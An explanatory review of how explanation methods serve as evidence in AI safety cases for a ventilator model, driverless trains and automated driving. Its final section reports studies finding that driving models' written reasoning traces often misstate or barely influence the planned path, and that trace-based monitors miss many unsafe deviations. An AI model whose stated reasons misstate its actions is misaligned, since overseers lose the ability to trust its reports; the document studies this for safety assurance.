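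The two undeveloped goals cover data quality and software correctness. The team left them open because the paper does not examine those subjects in detail. In the thesis, Jia gives reasons for the data choices, including consistent units, the handling of gaps and outliers, and a cohort that was 40% female. These reasons don't resolve the problem of values copied back from later hours or the absence of failed extubations from the test set.

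The safety argument includes no claim that the explanations are faithful. Goals G11 and G13 are only claims that the methods were reasonable choices, and the written reasons for those choices are general properties of the methods, such as DeepLIFT's ability to cope with abrupt changes in a network's gradients. A method can have these properties and still misrepresent a particular network. An assessor could ask for an extra goal under G10 that the importance scores accurately reflect what this CNN computes, and for test results to support it.

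No goal addresses timing, although the top claim is about timeliness. AUC-ROC measures how well the model ranks cases, not how many hours early or late its predictions are. For each test patient, the team could have recorded the time between the model's first prediction of readiness and the actual extubation. Doing the same for failed extubations would have shown how often the model predicted readiness when clinicians should have waited. Neither test needs an explanation method, and both would support the top claim more directly than anything in the diagram.

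Jia and colleagues conclude that explanation methods are valuable in safety assurance but not sufficient to assure safety. They also say that their evidence would not justify deployment, for which clinical trials would often be needed. They accept Rudin's point that post-hoc explanations cannot be completely faithful to the model. They also accept that an explanation can describe a model's behaviour without showing that the behaviour is right, and they leave that judgement to clinicians. But clinicians would struggle to judge the behaviour if the explanation is wrong, because they would be judging a different model from the one in use.

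### Later safety cases

The ventilator argument is part of a line of work at the University of York. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) had already proposed a reusable argument for interpretability. Three of the four people who developed the ventilator argument later contributed to a broader scheme, which *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes as a whole-system approach.

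The closest successor is another York thesis, *Assuring AI Safety for Managing Risk of Myocardial Infarction* (Ozturk, 2025), which builds a safety case for a model that predicts heart attacks in people with type 2 diabetes, using health records from Bradford. Its GSN diagram also cites feature attributions as evidence, this time from SHAP. The ventilator case used attributions to argue that the network had learned valid clinical associations, whereas Ozturk uses them to support the goal that a clinician can evaluate the model's outputs with the help of explanations. That goal is easier to defend, although SHAP plots alone don't show that clinicians evaluate the outputs well.

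Ozturk also uses a bow-tie diagram to analyse what an explanation can do after the model has made a mistake. The diagram puts an unwanted event in the middle, its causes and preventive barriers on the left, and its consequences and mitigating barriers on the right. Ozturk places SHAP mainly among the mitigating barriers, because it cannot stop the model from producing a wrong output. SHAP can help a doctor question a false alarm, but it offers less protection when the model wrongly rates a patient as low-risk, since that rating may never prompt a review.

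The ventilator model would have a similar blind spot. If it wrongly predicted that a patient was ready to come off the ventilator, clinicians would normally start a breathing trial, which might expose the mistake. But a wrong prediction that the patient still needed the ventilator would prompt no action, so the patient could stay on it for hours before anyone looked at the explanation.

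## Driverless trains: explainability as a requirement in the safety case

The ventilator safety case cited explanations as evidence but set no requirements for them. safe.trAIn, a German research project on driverless trains, went further and listed poor explainability among the problems its safety case had to resolve. Siemens led the project from January 2022 to March 2025. The 16 participating organisations included the research organisation Fraunhofer and the inspection companies TÜV NORD, TÜV Rheinland and TÜV SÜD. They built an example safety case for a system that detects obstacles in front of a regional train with no staff on board.

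### Why regional trains still have drivers

Driverless metros run on closed lines, where people and vehicles can rarely get in the way, but on an open regional line somebody has to watch for them. In TÜV Rheinland's final report, *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, Röhrig (2025) knows of no detection system that fully replaces the driver for this task.

The European railway software standard EN 50716 lists machine learning as "not recommended" at every safety integrity level from 1 to 4. Railway engineers use these levels to grade safety functions by how dependable they must be. Developers may still use machine learning, but Röhrig explains that they have to justify doing so and show, case by case, that their safety measures are effective enough for the required level.

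In an outside review, *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, Thomas and Conrad (2025) report that safe.trAIn considered a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate. This means roughly that the system could miss one in every hundred obstacles it was supposed to detect. For comparison, they cite a study in which human drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility.

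Supporting the 1% figure by testing alone, at the usual 95% confidence, would take at least 299 independent encounters without a miss, and they would have to be representative of real service. A system that failed exactly 1% of the time would still get through 299 encounters without a miss about 5% of the time, since $0.99^{299} \approx 0.05$. Weiß, Drabek and colleagues note in *safe.trAIn*, Fraunhofer's final report, that the project's recordings from its test site contained two people.

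### From a concern to a piece of evidence

The partners organised their argument with a four-step method called the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns. A concern is an underlying problem specific to AI that may make the system less safe. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) apply the method to the train's track detector, a network that marks which pixels of a camera image belong to the track.

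1. Safety engineers, AI specialists and railway experts draw up a list of concerns, starting from published lists. They drop any that do not apply and add any that are missing.
2. They break each concern into sub-goals until each one is specific enough to measure. Nobody can measure robustness in general, but a tester can measure how well the detector works with dust on the lens.
3. For each sub-goal they write a verifiable requirement, a statement that the evidence can show to be true or false.
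4. They choose a metric or a mitigation, assign it to a phase of the lifecycle and apply it. If the requirement fails, they correct the problem and measure again.

| Concern | Sub-goal | Verifiable requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate data labels | Labels are accurate in practice | A person has reviewed more than *x*% of them | Inspection of a sample |
| Problems with synthetic data | The detector performs similarly on real and synthetic images | The scores differ by at most ε | Performance test |
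| Problems with synthetic data | The detector perceives both kinds of image similarly | Neuron activity differs by at most a second ε | Comparison of activation patterns |
| Lack of robustness | The detector copes with the stated operating conditions | The score reaches a set minimum in every condition | Tests on altered images |
| Lack of robustness | Deliberate attacks are not relevant here | A team of experts approves the argument | Written argument |

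The synthetic-data rows matter because real pictures of railway accidents are scarce. Schnitzer and colleagues write the performance requirement as

$$|PI(D_{real}) - PI(D_{synth})| \le \varepsilon$$

where *PI* is a performance score and each *D* a set of images. The score here is the average overlap between the area the detector marks and the true area of the track. A detector that scored a dismal 0.40 on both sets would pass, so this requirement can support the use of synthetic images but cannot show that the detector is good enough.

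The neuron comparison draws partly on explainability research. Testers record which neurons respond to each set of images and measure how far the two patterns differ. This is the closest the worked examples come to testing an explanation against a threshold. But Schnitzer and colleagues give no value for ε or any other numerical threshold in the example, because they want a team of experts to set each one for the application. They also warn that thresholds for a single component can create false confidence, since the component's effect on the safety of the whole train may be unclear.

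*Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes how the partners fitted these steps into a lifecycle that combines the railway standard EN 50126 with AMLAS and other guidance. A software pipeline computes many of the metrics automatically and passes the results to the safety case, so developers can repeat the measurements whenever they retrain a model. Other evidence still needs human judgement. For example, experts have to review design decisions, and somebody has to interpret the three-dimensional histograms that one data-quality tool produces.

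### The evidence on "lack of explainability"

"Lack of explainability" is number 15 of the 22 concerns that Zeller and Schnitzer list. They assign it to the phase in which developers train and verify the model, and they count it among the concerns that developers can show to be sufficiently mitigated using existing methods. The evidence they name is "explainability evaluations", for which they cite a general 2021 survey of interpretability methods by Linardatos and colleagues. Developers can use the survey to find methods, but it is not evidence that anyone understands this particular detector. Zeller and Schnitzer also give no threshold for deciding whether someone does.

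Weiß and colleagues give a fuller account of what the partners did. An early inventory found very few metrics for explainability, so Fraunhofer proposed four additions:

- CLRP, which produces a separate heatmap for each type of object. It explains only one image at a time and needs a lot of computing.
- Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions behind a prediction, again one image at a time.
- SHAP, which would have to score groups of pixels, at a high computing cost.
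- A soft decision tree, which could replace the network or produce rules describing it. As a replacement it performed much worse, and as a source of rules it scaled badly to complex networks.

Fraunhofer then asked the partners, in an anonymous survey, which of these would add most to the safety argument, and passed the answers to the teams developing the methods. The survey could show what engineers expected to find useful, but not whether the explanations would be faithful. The partners also looked for an established rule for deciding when a property has enough metrics, but found none, and existing standards were too abstract to provide one.

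One metric aimed mainly at this concern did produce a number. Analysts used ScrutinAI, a visual tool for exploring test results, to search for weaknesses in the network that detects people. If they worked for *h* hours out of an expected *H*, the score was

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} h/H & \text{if they found no unacceptable weakness} \\ 0 & \text{if they found one} \end{cases}$$

A development version of the network, tested on a public set of railway images, scored 0. It detected 849 of 4,995 people, or about 17%. Many of the people it missed may have been too far away to matter. The analysts assumed that the network could acceptably miss people under 30 pixels tall but not anyone 36 pixels tall, and they left the final limit to safety and AI experts. The network also missed people in crowded streets, detected one person while missing another standing alongside, and raised false alarms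 on railway equipment. The analysts suggested excluding inner-city areas from the approved operating conditions.

These findings are useful to developers, but the score is a strange measure of explainability because it rises with the hours an analyst spends without finding a serious fault. A careless analyst could therefore give the same network a higher score than a skilled one would. ScrutinAI also shows where the network fails without showing what it computes. False alarms on railway equipment suggest that the network has learned a misleading association, but developers would need another method to identify it.

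A related Fraunhofer tool automatically searches for groups of people that the network detects badly, using labels such as age or clothing that a second AI model assigns. In a comparison on face images, some rival tools found groups with worse performance, but Fraunhofer's gave descriptions that were easier to interpret and act on. Safety engineers need to know about the worst group even if it is hard to describe, so they would probably want both kinds of tool. The labels are also a weak point because the second model was much less accurate on real street and railway images than on synthetic ones.

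TÜV Rheinland examined the example safety case at the end of the project. Röhrig reports that what the heatmaps show depends heavily on subjective interpretation, and also found weaknesses in the explainability of the individual AI components. Zeller and Schnitzer give a more favourable account, which is hard to reconcile with these findings, although they may mean only that suitable methods exist. Weiß and colleagues confirm that the partners had not defined thresholds for their metrics, and so could judge only qualitatively how much each metric contributed to the safety case.

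A requirement for explainability can be more precise than this. An invented one might read: "When testers blank out the region the heatmap highlights, the detector misses the person in at least 95% of cases, and when they blank out an equally large region elsewhere, it misses the person in at most 5%." An assessor could check this without judging whether the heatmap looks sensible. But it would test only whether the highlighted region matters to the output, so a detector that recognised people by their orange vests could still pass.

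More ambitiously, Thomas and Conrad suggest using explanation methods to recover some of the traceability that engineers lose when a trained network replaces code. They would divide the operating conditions into many small, precisely described situations, specify the right behaviour in each, and use explanation methods to find the parts of the network that produce it. However, the same neurons may contribute to many behaviours, so a link from a requirement to part of a network would be much less precise than a link to a line of code. The idea is still a proposal, and its value would depend on the explanations being faithful.

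### Transparency for whom?

Concern 4 is an "inappropriate degree of transparency to stakeholders". As evidence, Zeller and Schnitzer call for documentation of development and data management throughout the lifecycle, and for a user manual that describes the basics of how the model makes decisions. They set no threshold here either.

Both documents are useful, but more to some stakeholders than to others. An assessor can use the development records to check which data went into which model. The user of a train without staff is presumably the operating company, whose control-room workers may have to decide what to do when the train stops unexpectedly. They can learn from a manual how the detector works in general, but not what it reacted to in that case. An investigator would need the stored camera frames, the detector's outputs and the exact software version.

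Each group probably needs its own transparency requirement, since what is appropriate for one group can be useless to another. For control-room staff, the requirement might be that people who have read the manual can tell, in at least 18 of 20 recorded situations, whether the train was within its approved operating conditions. The numbers are invented, but a company could run such a test in an afternoon.

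Links can break easily, and the project's own records contain an example. Weiß and colleagues say that one of their tools helps with concern number 23, data drift, but in Zeller and Schnitzer's list data drift is number 21, and there is no number 23. The two documents probably used different versions of the list. An assessor could sort this out quickly, but in a real safety case with hundreds of links, somebody would have to keep the numbering consistent.

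### What the project could not show

Zeller and Schnitzer name four concerns for which the project could not demonstrate mitigation:

- Problems with synthetic data. The partners had a theoretical argument for handling the gap between synthetic and real images but could not show that they had closed it.
- Unreliability in corner cases. Developers would need a way to identify the rare situations within the operating conditions, and a dependable way to detect situations absent from the training data.
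- Uncertainty. The project did not address it.
- Data drift, meaning changes in the operating environment after approval. Published methods exist, but the partners had not applied them to the train.

They set aside a fifth, concept drift. They argue that the obstacles will not change much because people will not evolve during a train's lifetime. But people's clothes and vehicles will change, so the monitoring for data drift would have to catch those changes.

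Fraunhofer tried out a detector for unfamiliar objects. It compares each part of an image with a small library of known object types, each built from five to ten example pictures, and marks anything that matches none of them as unknown. On altered images from the test site, it marked a shopping trolley on the track as unknown. It also marked a small signal between the two tracks, because the library did not include that type of signal. The detector worked as designed, but a train that braked for every unknown object would stop for ordinary railway equipment.

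Röhrig concludes that detection performance was not yet sufficient and that the safety case was unconvincing in many respects, including its choice of thresholds and the size and representativeness of its tests. TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* adds that the system did not reach the required detection range of 600 metres. Both inspection companies still consider the general approach promising if developers carry it out more thoroughly. Their criticism is more persuasive than their praise because, as project partners, they were not fully independent.

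Perhaps the most practical result for an assessor is a new section in the technical safety report, which the project called "Section 2½". It covers the uncertainties typical of AI, especially dangerous malfunctions that testers found but developers could not fix. Röhrig explains that developers often cannot change one behaviour of a trained model without unwanted effects on its other behaviours. The section lists known faults, which an assessor can judge more easily than a general claim that the model is explainable.

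Driverless operation on the main railway network has since begun with a much easier task. Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation* describes a demonstration in which a Siemens train prepared itself for service and ran driverless between its parking track and its starting point. Digitale Schiene Deutschland limits this use to trains without passengers travelling at 40 km/h or less. With the same braking force, a train at 40 km/h stops in one-sixteenth of the distance it would need at 160 km/h, so the detector needs a much shorter range.

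### SAFEXPLAIN and the three runtime checks

SAFEXPLAIN, a project the European Union funded from October 2022 to September 2025, worked on one of the concerns that safe.trAIn left open. It covered road vehicles, trains and spacecraft. Zeller and Schnitzer take their definitions of uncertainty from a 2023 paper by Brando and colleagues. CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, lists that paper among SAFEXPLAIN's publications under *SAFE AND EXPLAINABLE CRITICAL EMBEDDED SYSTEMS BASED ON AI*.

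SAFEXPLAIN's development lifecycle, *AI-FSM* (2024), is an annex to conventional safety management. It keeps the V-model, in which each design step has a matching test, and adds the phases that AI requires. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, which covers the project up to March 2024, mentions steps for choosing training and validation data, training the model and running it in service.

The project also distinguishes three degrees of AI involvement in safety. The AI may supply additional safety information, intervene in how the system manages safety, or carry out the safety function itself. For example, a hypothetical AI camera that watches train doors might warn staff about a crowded platform, signal for the doors to stay open while conventional sensors make the final decision, or decide alone whether the doors may close. A wrong output matters more at each step because fewer other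 safeguards can catch it. BSC, the Barcelona research centre that coordinated the project, describes a set of increasingly complex safety designs for the different degrees.

AIODP's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) describes the railway case study. Neural networks would detect people and obstacles on the track and near the train doors and estimate their positions. Both these networks and conventional software would contribute to the safety function.

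While the system runs, additional components check whether to trust each prediction. According to CORDIS, they look for three problems:

- The input differs from the training data. A dog might appear in front of a system that learned only to recognise people.
- The model cannot make a trustworthy prediction even though the input resembles its training data.
- The input does not contain enough information, for example because one object partly hides another.

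CORDIS reports that "relevant entities in the domain" assessed the lifecycle positively, but it names neither the assessors nor their criteria. It also reports that the partners had moved the case studies onto the project's computer hardware, a necessary step that does not show how many people or obstacles the system would detect. The project results listed on CORDIS include plans, interim reports and an early assessment of the case studies, but no final evaluation with error rates. Without one, an assessor cannot tell whether the three checks would make a train safer.

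### Is a confidence signal an explanation?

CORDIS describes SAFEXPLAIN's aim as finding ways to "explain whether predictions can be trusted". An explanation in the usual sense gives the reason a model produced an output, while a confidence signal estimates whether the output is likely to be right. If a detector reports a clear track and a runtime check warns that the view is partly blocked, the operator learns why the report may be unreliable, but not why the detector made it.

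This may be more useful than a heatmap on a moving train. No one on board has time to interpret an image, but software can slow the train as soon as a check fails. An assessor can also measure how well the checks work without understanding the network. Suppose a detector misses people on the track in 50 of 1,000 separate encounters. If the checks flag 45 of those misses in time for the train to stop, the failure rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, which would meet safe.trAIn's 1% objective.

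The assessor would also have to count false alarms. If the system examines ten images a second and the checks flag 1% of images showing a clear track, they will raise an alarm every ten seconds on average. The developer could require several flags in a row before the train reacts, but that would delay the response to a person on the track.

Confidence signals can also miss faults that an explanation might reveal. Suppose the people who labelled the training images consistently overlooked anyone standing beside a signal mast, and the network learned not to detect them. A new image of someone beside a mast would resemble the training data, the network's confidence would be high, and the view would be clear, so all three checks could pass. A faithful explanation could show that the mast was suppressing the detection, if someone thought to examine a case like this.

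HiPEAC's *Explainable AI for systems with functional safety requirements* describes a broader SAFEXPLAIN approach, "explainability by design", in which developers build explanation methods into the lifecycle from the start. This could help them find such faults before the train enters service.

*Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025), by project partner exida, describes how the intended function should work in relevant situations on roads, on railways and in space. A triggering condition is a circumstance that can set off unsafe behaviour, such as low sun shining into a camera. For each condition, an assessor could ask which of the three checks should respond, then run the scenario to see whether it does.

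## Automated driving: matching explanation methods to the clauses of safety standards

The safe.trAIn partners listed explainability as a safety concern without specifying what an adequate explanation must contain. To answer that question for road vehicles, Priyadershi and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA derived 19 criteria from the safety standards and asked which kinds of explanation could, in principle, meet each one. They conclude that at three of seven lifecycle stages only causal methods produce the kind of output the criteria require, and that researchers on automated driving hardly use these methods.

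### Three standards for one car

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems, such as a memory chip failure that stops an automated car from braking for a pedestrian. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could avoid the harm. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) point out in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* that the last rating assumes an attentive driver, so it cannot apply directly to a car without one.

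Even when every part works as designed, the camera may fail to pick out a pedestrian against low sun. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such hazards, which arise without any fault because the specification or the system's performance was not good enough. The low sun is a triggering condition, a term exida also uses in its scenario catalogue. ISO considers these hazards particularly relevant to functions that use machine learning.

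ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It includes a causal model of how an AI system comes to perform inadequately, which engineers use to derive safety requirements. It leaves the hazard analysis of the whole vehicle to the other two standards. Which of the three standards apply depends on the function. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) examines an AI component that estimates a car battery's remaining charge. The component has no complex sensors, so ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 are enough. A camera-based pedestrian detector needs all three.

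ISO/PAS 8800 gives engineers little help in choosing an explanation method. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) notes that the specification requires rigorous traceability from vehicle safety down to the AI model but offers no specific method for achieving it. Skoglund and colleagues list explainability techniques, along with robustness and statistical tests, among seven kinds of test that can supplement traditional ones, but they don't say which technique suits which purpose.

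Anyone who ties explanation methods to clause numbers will have to redo part of the work, because the clauses are about to change. ISO lists both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 as due for revision. A series of AI safety standards is also in preparation, including ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*.

### From a clause to a criterion

Clause 6.7.1 of ISO/PAS 8800 describes a cause-and-effect chain. A triggering condition activates a fault or an insufficiency, which produces an AI error, and the error can spread through the AI system. Clauses 13.3.1 to 13.3.3 require a safety analysis that identifies the errors, faults and insufficiencies in such chains. Priyadershi and colleagues derive criterion H1 from these clauses: "output contains a directed causal path from input condition to hazardous behaviour."

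A method can satisfy, partly satisfy or fail each criterion. It satisfies H1 if its output always contains a directed path, partly satisfies it if the output implies a direction without guaranteeing one, and fails if the output cannot represent direction. A structural causal model satisfies H1 because it consists of directed links. A counterfactual explanation partly satisfies it because it shows one path at a time. SHAP fails because it returns a ranked list of features.

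A SHAP ranking does not show how the features affect each other. Suppose SHAP ranks fog as the most important reason a detector missed a pedestrian, followed by low image contrast. In one car, the fog lowered the contrast, which caused the miss. In another, the fog hid the pedestrian's legs, and a dirty lens separately lowered the contrast. Software that restores contrast would fix the problem in the first car but only part of it in the second. SHAP can give the same ranking for both cars, so an engineer cannot tell from it whether the software would work. More accurate scores would not help, because they still would not show whether the fog lowered the contrast.

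The other criteria for hazard identification are the size of each effect (H2), control for confounding (H3) and a list of triggering conditions (H4). For incident investigation, the evidence must locate the fault (I1), separate the root cause from its symptoms (I2), classify the trigger as known or unknown (I3) and help engineers update the safety case (I4). Priyadershi and colleagues say that H1 follows the wording of its clauses in the standards, whereas H3 generalises from a table that mentions an advantage of Bayesian networks, which are graphs of probabilistic dependence.

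### Pearl's three levels of causal question

The scoring relies on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal questions: association, intervention and counterfactual. The following example uses invented rates of missed stop signs for a detector.

| | Clear air | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 2% | 4% |
| Darkness | 10% | 12% |

Association concerns what tends to occur together in the recorded data. Suppose 80% of the foggy frames but only 10% of the clear frames were recorded in darkness. The detector then misses 10.4% of signs in the foggy frames and 2.8% in the clear frames, a difference of 7.6 percentage points.

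An intervention changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. Adding artificial fog raises the miss rate by only 2 points, in both daylight and darkness. Pearl writes the recorded rate as $P(\text{miss} \mid \text{fog})$ and the rate after an intervention as $P(\text{miss} \mid do(\text{fog}))$. The two rates differ because darkness is a confounder, a factor related to both the supposed cause (fog) and the effect (misses). A developer who confused them would greatly overestimate the benefit of a fog filter.

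A counterfactual question concerns one event that has already happened, such as whether a car that missed a sign in fog after dark would also have missed it in clear air. Out of 100 such signs, the detector misses 12 in fog and would miss 10 in clear air. If the detector never catches a sign in fog that it would miss in clear air, 10 of the 12 misses would have happened anyway, and fog made the difference in only the other two. An investigator needs this kind of answer, but it depends on an assumption about fog that miss rates alone cannot confirm.

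Priyadershi and colleagues place SHAP, saliency maps and reasoning traces at the level of association. They argue that better engineering cannot raise a method to a higher level, so none of the three can supply an effect size in the sense of H2 or identify a root cause in the sense of I2. This claim is slightly too strong for SHAP, because an analyst who changes a model's inputs and reruns it is intervening on the model, and some ways of computing Shapley values in effect average the results of such changes. The scores still don't show which inputs affect which others, so the verdict on H1 stands.

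### Six kinds of method, seven stages

The team scored six classes of method on all 19 criteria, 114 marks in total. Grad-CAM, which safe.trAIn also considered, represents saliency maps.

| Method | Satisfies | Partly satisfies | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Reasoning trace | 3 | 9 | 7 |
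| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

To compare the methods at one stage, they gave 2 points for each criterion a method satisfies, 1 for a partial mark and 0 for a failure. They then computed the gap

$$\Delta = \frac{\max_{m \in K} \sigma(m) - \max_{m \in N} \sigma(m)}{2|C|}$$

where $\sigma(m)$ is a method's total at that stage, $K$ contains the two causal methods (structural causal models and causal tracing), $N$ contains the four others and $|C|$ is the number of criteria. Hazard identification has four criteria, so the maximum is 8. The structural causal model scored 8 and the best non-causal method, the counterfactual explanation, scored 3. The gap is therefore (8 − 3)/8 = 62.5%. Priyadershi and colleagues treat a causal method as necessary wherever the gap is at least 30%.

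| Lifecycle stage | Criteria | Gap | Causal method necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | 4 | 62.5% | Yes |
| Safety requirements | 2 | Tie | No |
| Data management | 3 | 50% | Yes |
| Model development | 1 | Reasoning trace ahead | No |
| Model verification | 2 | Tie | No |
| Runtime monitoring | 3 | Tie | No |
| Incident investigation | 4 | 50% | Yes |

The result for data management is less obvious than the other two. Engineers must identify which triggering conditions the training data under-represent and trace each condition to a requirement on the data. SHAP scores for individual cases do not describe gaps in a dataset. A count of foggy images might, but it is not an explanation method, so it was not in the comparison.

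Developers have more choice at the four stages where causal methods were not necessary. SHAP is admissible for safety requirements and verification, and Grad-CAM for verification only. In runtime monitoring, structural causal models and reasoning traces both scored 4 out of 6, because the criteria require a usable warning signal, not a causal chain.

Priyadershi and colleagues examined two surveys of published work on automated driving, one covering 84 papers. SHAP was the most frequent method, and neither survey recorded structural causal models or causal tracing at any lifecycle stage. They inferred this from the surveys' categories and did not recode the original papers.

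### The pilot on 1,996 driving clips

To see what the methods return in practice, the team used 1,996 clips from NVIDIA's driving data and a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and produces text and a planned path. They altered the clips in seven ways: brightness, darkness, random noise, fog, rain, motion blur and blocked sensors. They applied each at several severities, making 39 altered versions of every clip, and measured how much each alteration changed the planned path.

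The team fitted the causal model with search algorithms that look for a graph consistent with the data. The algorithms use a statistical test to check whether two variables remain associated once the others are taken into account, with a threshold for how strong the evidence must be. At the strict threshold of 0.01, the test has about a 1% chance of finding an association where none exists. The team repeated the fit on ten random divisions of the clips.

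| Alteration | Causal model, threshold 0.01 | Causal model, threshold 0.05 | Clean versus altered clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, darkness, noise | Found in all ten fits | Found in all ten fits | Effect found |
| Fog | Never found | Found in all ten fits | Effect found |
| Rain, motion blur, blocked sensors | Never found | Never found | Effect found |

The causal model recovered three of the seven alterations at the strict threshold, while a simple comparison of clean and altered clips recovered all seven. The model still missed rain, motion blur and blocked sensors at a threshold of 0.10. Priyadershi and colleagues attribute these misses to the statistical test. The three alterations have smaller effects, and each has a severity of zero in at least 92% of the rows, which makes the association hard to detect.

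The missing arrows are the pilot's most worrying result for a safety engineer. An engineer who read the graph as a list of dangers would conclude that rain does not affect the planned path, and might leave rain out of the triggering conditions. The omission would be easy to overlook because the graph looks complete and satisfies H1.

The simple comparison is a controlled experiment, because the team added the rain and kept everything else in the clip the same. Its result is therefore the effect of an intervention in Pearl's sense. Priyadershi and colleagues undersell the comparison when they describe it as correlational and suggest using such methods to screen for problems before a causal analysis. It gives an effect size of the kind needed for H2 without any fitted graph. It cannot show the steps between the rain and the changed path, which a correct causal model would help identify.

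SHAP was at a disadvantage in the pilot because it explained the driving model only indirectly, through a second, tree-based model that the team had trained to predict how far the path would move. That second model accounted for only about 12% of the variation on clips it had not seen, so SHAP could hardly have explained well why paths changed.

The team also tested whether a program could identify the alteration from signals further down the chain, which is roughly what an investigator has to do after an accident. Structural causal models have the highest possible rating for incident investigation, but on this system the program was right 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for always guessing the most common alteration.

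### The stop signal in a brightened image

In one case, all three methods in the pilot failed together. The car was approaching a stop signal at low speed, and the team had brightened the image. The planned path deviated by 32.4 metres on the team's measure, more than double the 14.8-metre threshold for the worst quarter of cases.

- SHAP ranked brightness eighth. Four of its top five features described the shape of the path, which had changed because of the brightness.
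- The reasoning trace gave the same action, target and reason as before.
- The causal model named brightness only because the dataset's own labels recorded it. When it had to work from the signals it had learned to use, it pointed to a later step in the chain, a symptom.

An investigator at a real crash would have no label recording the cause, so the causal model would be little help. The reasoning trace's failure is also less informative than it seems, because the team picked the case from a group it had defined as failures with an unchanged trace. The 19,461 altered clips with the largest deviations are a fairer test. Some part of the trace changed in 48.4% of them, so a monitor that watched the trace would have missed slightly more than half.

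SHAP still ranked the true alteration among its top five features in 52.9% of comparable cases. That rate might be enough to help an engineer decide what to check first, but it is too low to support a finding about a crash.

### Do driving models act on their stated reasons?

Reasoning traces appeal to safety engineers because a sentence such as "slow down because the lead vehicle is braking" looks like the directed chain they need. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested whether a change in the trace at least warns of a change in the planned path. They used Alpamayo-R1, an NVIDIA model that writes a one-sentence reason and plans a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds. They applied each of eight distortions to 1,996 clips and compared the outputs with those for the clean images.

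When the wording of the trace changed, the path deviated by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the wording stayed the same. The ratio, 5.3, is more meaningful than the distances because the paper's formula combines all 64 points into one number. The typical distance per point is about an eighth of each figure, or 2.7 and 0.5 metres. The paper counts a deviation above 5 metres as unsafe and describes it as enough to cross several lanes at motorway speed, but that threshold is only about 0.6 metres per point, which need not take a car out of its lane.

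They also report a correlation of 0.99 between changed traces and changed paths, which Priyadershi and colleagues cite in the rubric paper. This figure is calculated from eight averages, one for each distortion. Heavier distortion changes more sentences and more paths, so the averages correlate almost perfectly. Across individual clips, the correlation is 0.53. Used as an alarm, a changed sentence caught 65% of the deviations they counted as unsafe and gave a false alarm in 10% of the other cases. The alarm also requires a clean image of the same moment for comparison, which a car in fog does not have. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing traces from one moment to the next instead, but had not yet tested this.

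They call the link correlational, since the sentence and the path may both depend on something earlier in the network. Testing whether the sentence influences the path requires changing the sentence. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four driving models. They rewrote a model's own reason, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", fed it back in with the same images, and recorded how far the path moved. They subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase that kept the meaning, and used the effect of blanking out the cameras for comparison.

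For Alpamayo-1.5, the successor to R1, reversing the decision moved the path about 19% as far as blanking out the cameras did. For AutoVLA, from another developer, the figure was 8% on one of the two datasets, while deleting the text altogether gave 19%. AutoVLA's path apparently depends on having some text in that position, but only slightly on what the text means.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited traces matched the paths. For scenes where the trace gave a direction, left or right, they compared it with the side the path ended on.

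| Model | Path ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 187 of 202 scenes | 93% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 scenes | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 scenes | 46% |

The Alpamayo models did no better than chance. The test's design may partly explain this, because some of their statements concern small movements around an obstacle, and a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of where it started. But the result leaves little reason to accept an Alpamayo trace as a description of the manoeuvre.

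AutoVLA's stated direction nearly always matches its path, yet changing the content of the text hardly changes the path. These results are compatible because, in Pearl's terms, the first is an association and the second is the result of an intervention. The most likely explanation is that the images and driving instructions determine both the stated direction and the path. An assessor who only compared traces with recorded drives would rate AutoVLA's explanations as excellent, although the stated reason has little effect on what the car does.

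*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports an even weaker link between the text and the path. When its tests supplied contradictory reasons for the same scene, such as emergency braking and aggressive acceleration, the paths stayed nearly identical as long as the model had either the images or the car's recent motion. It found that the text had no measurable influence on Alpamayo-1.5 in any configuration, which conflicts with the modest effect that Manalu and colleagues measured. The results may differ because one test altered the model's own sentence and the other inserted a new one. Under either result, the path depends mainly on something other than the text.

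Writing the reason may still improve the driving. Alpamayo-R1's average error was 11.8% lower when Priyadershi and Frtunikj let it write its reasoning trace than when they limited it to a single token of text. That limit also reduced the model's computation, so the gain could come from the additional computation rather than the reasons.

Traces respond to changes in the scene. Manalu and colleagues used image-editing software to remove the object given as the reason in a model's trace, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. The new traces no longer cited the missing object, but sometimes the new path did not carry out the manoeuvre in the new trace. A trace can therefore describe the road accurately but misstate what the car will do.

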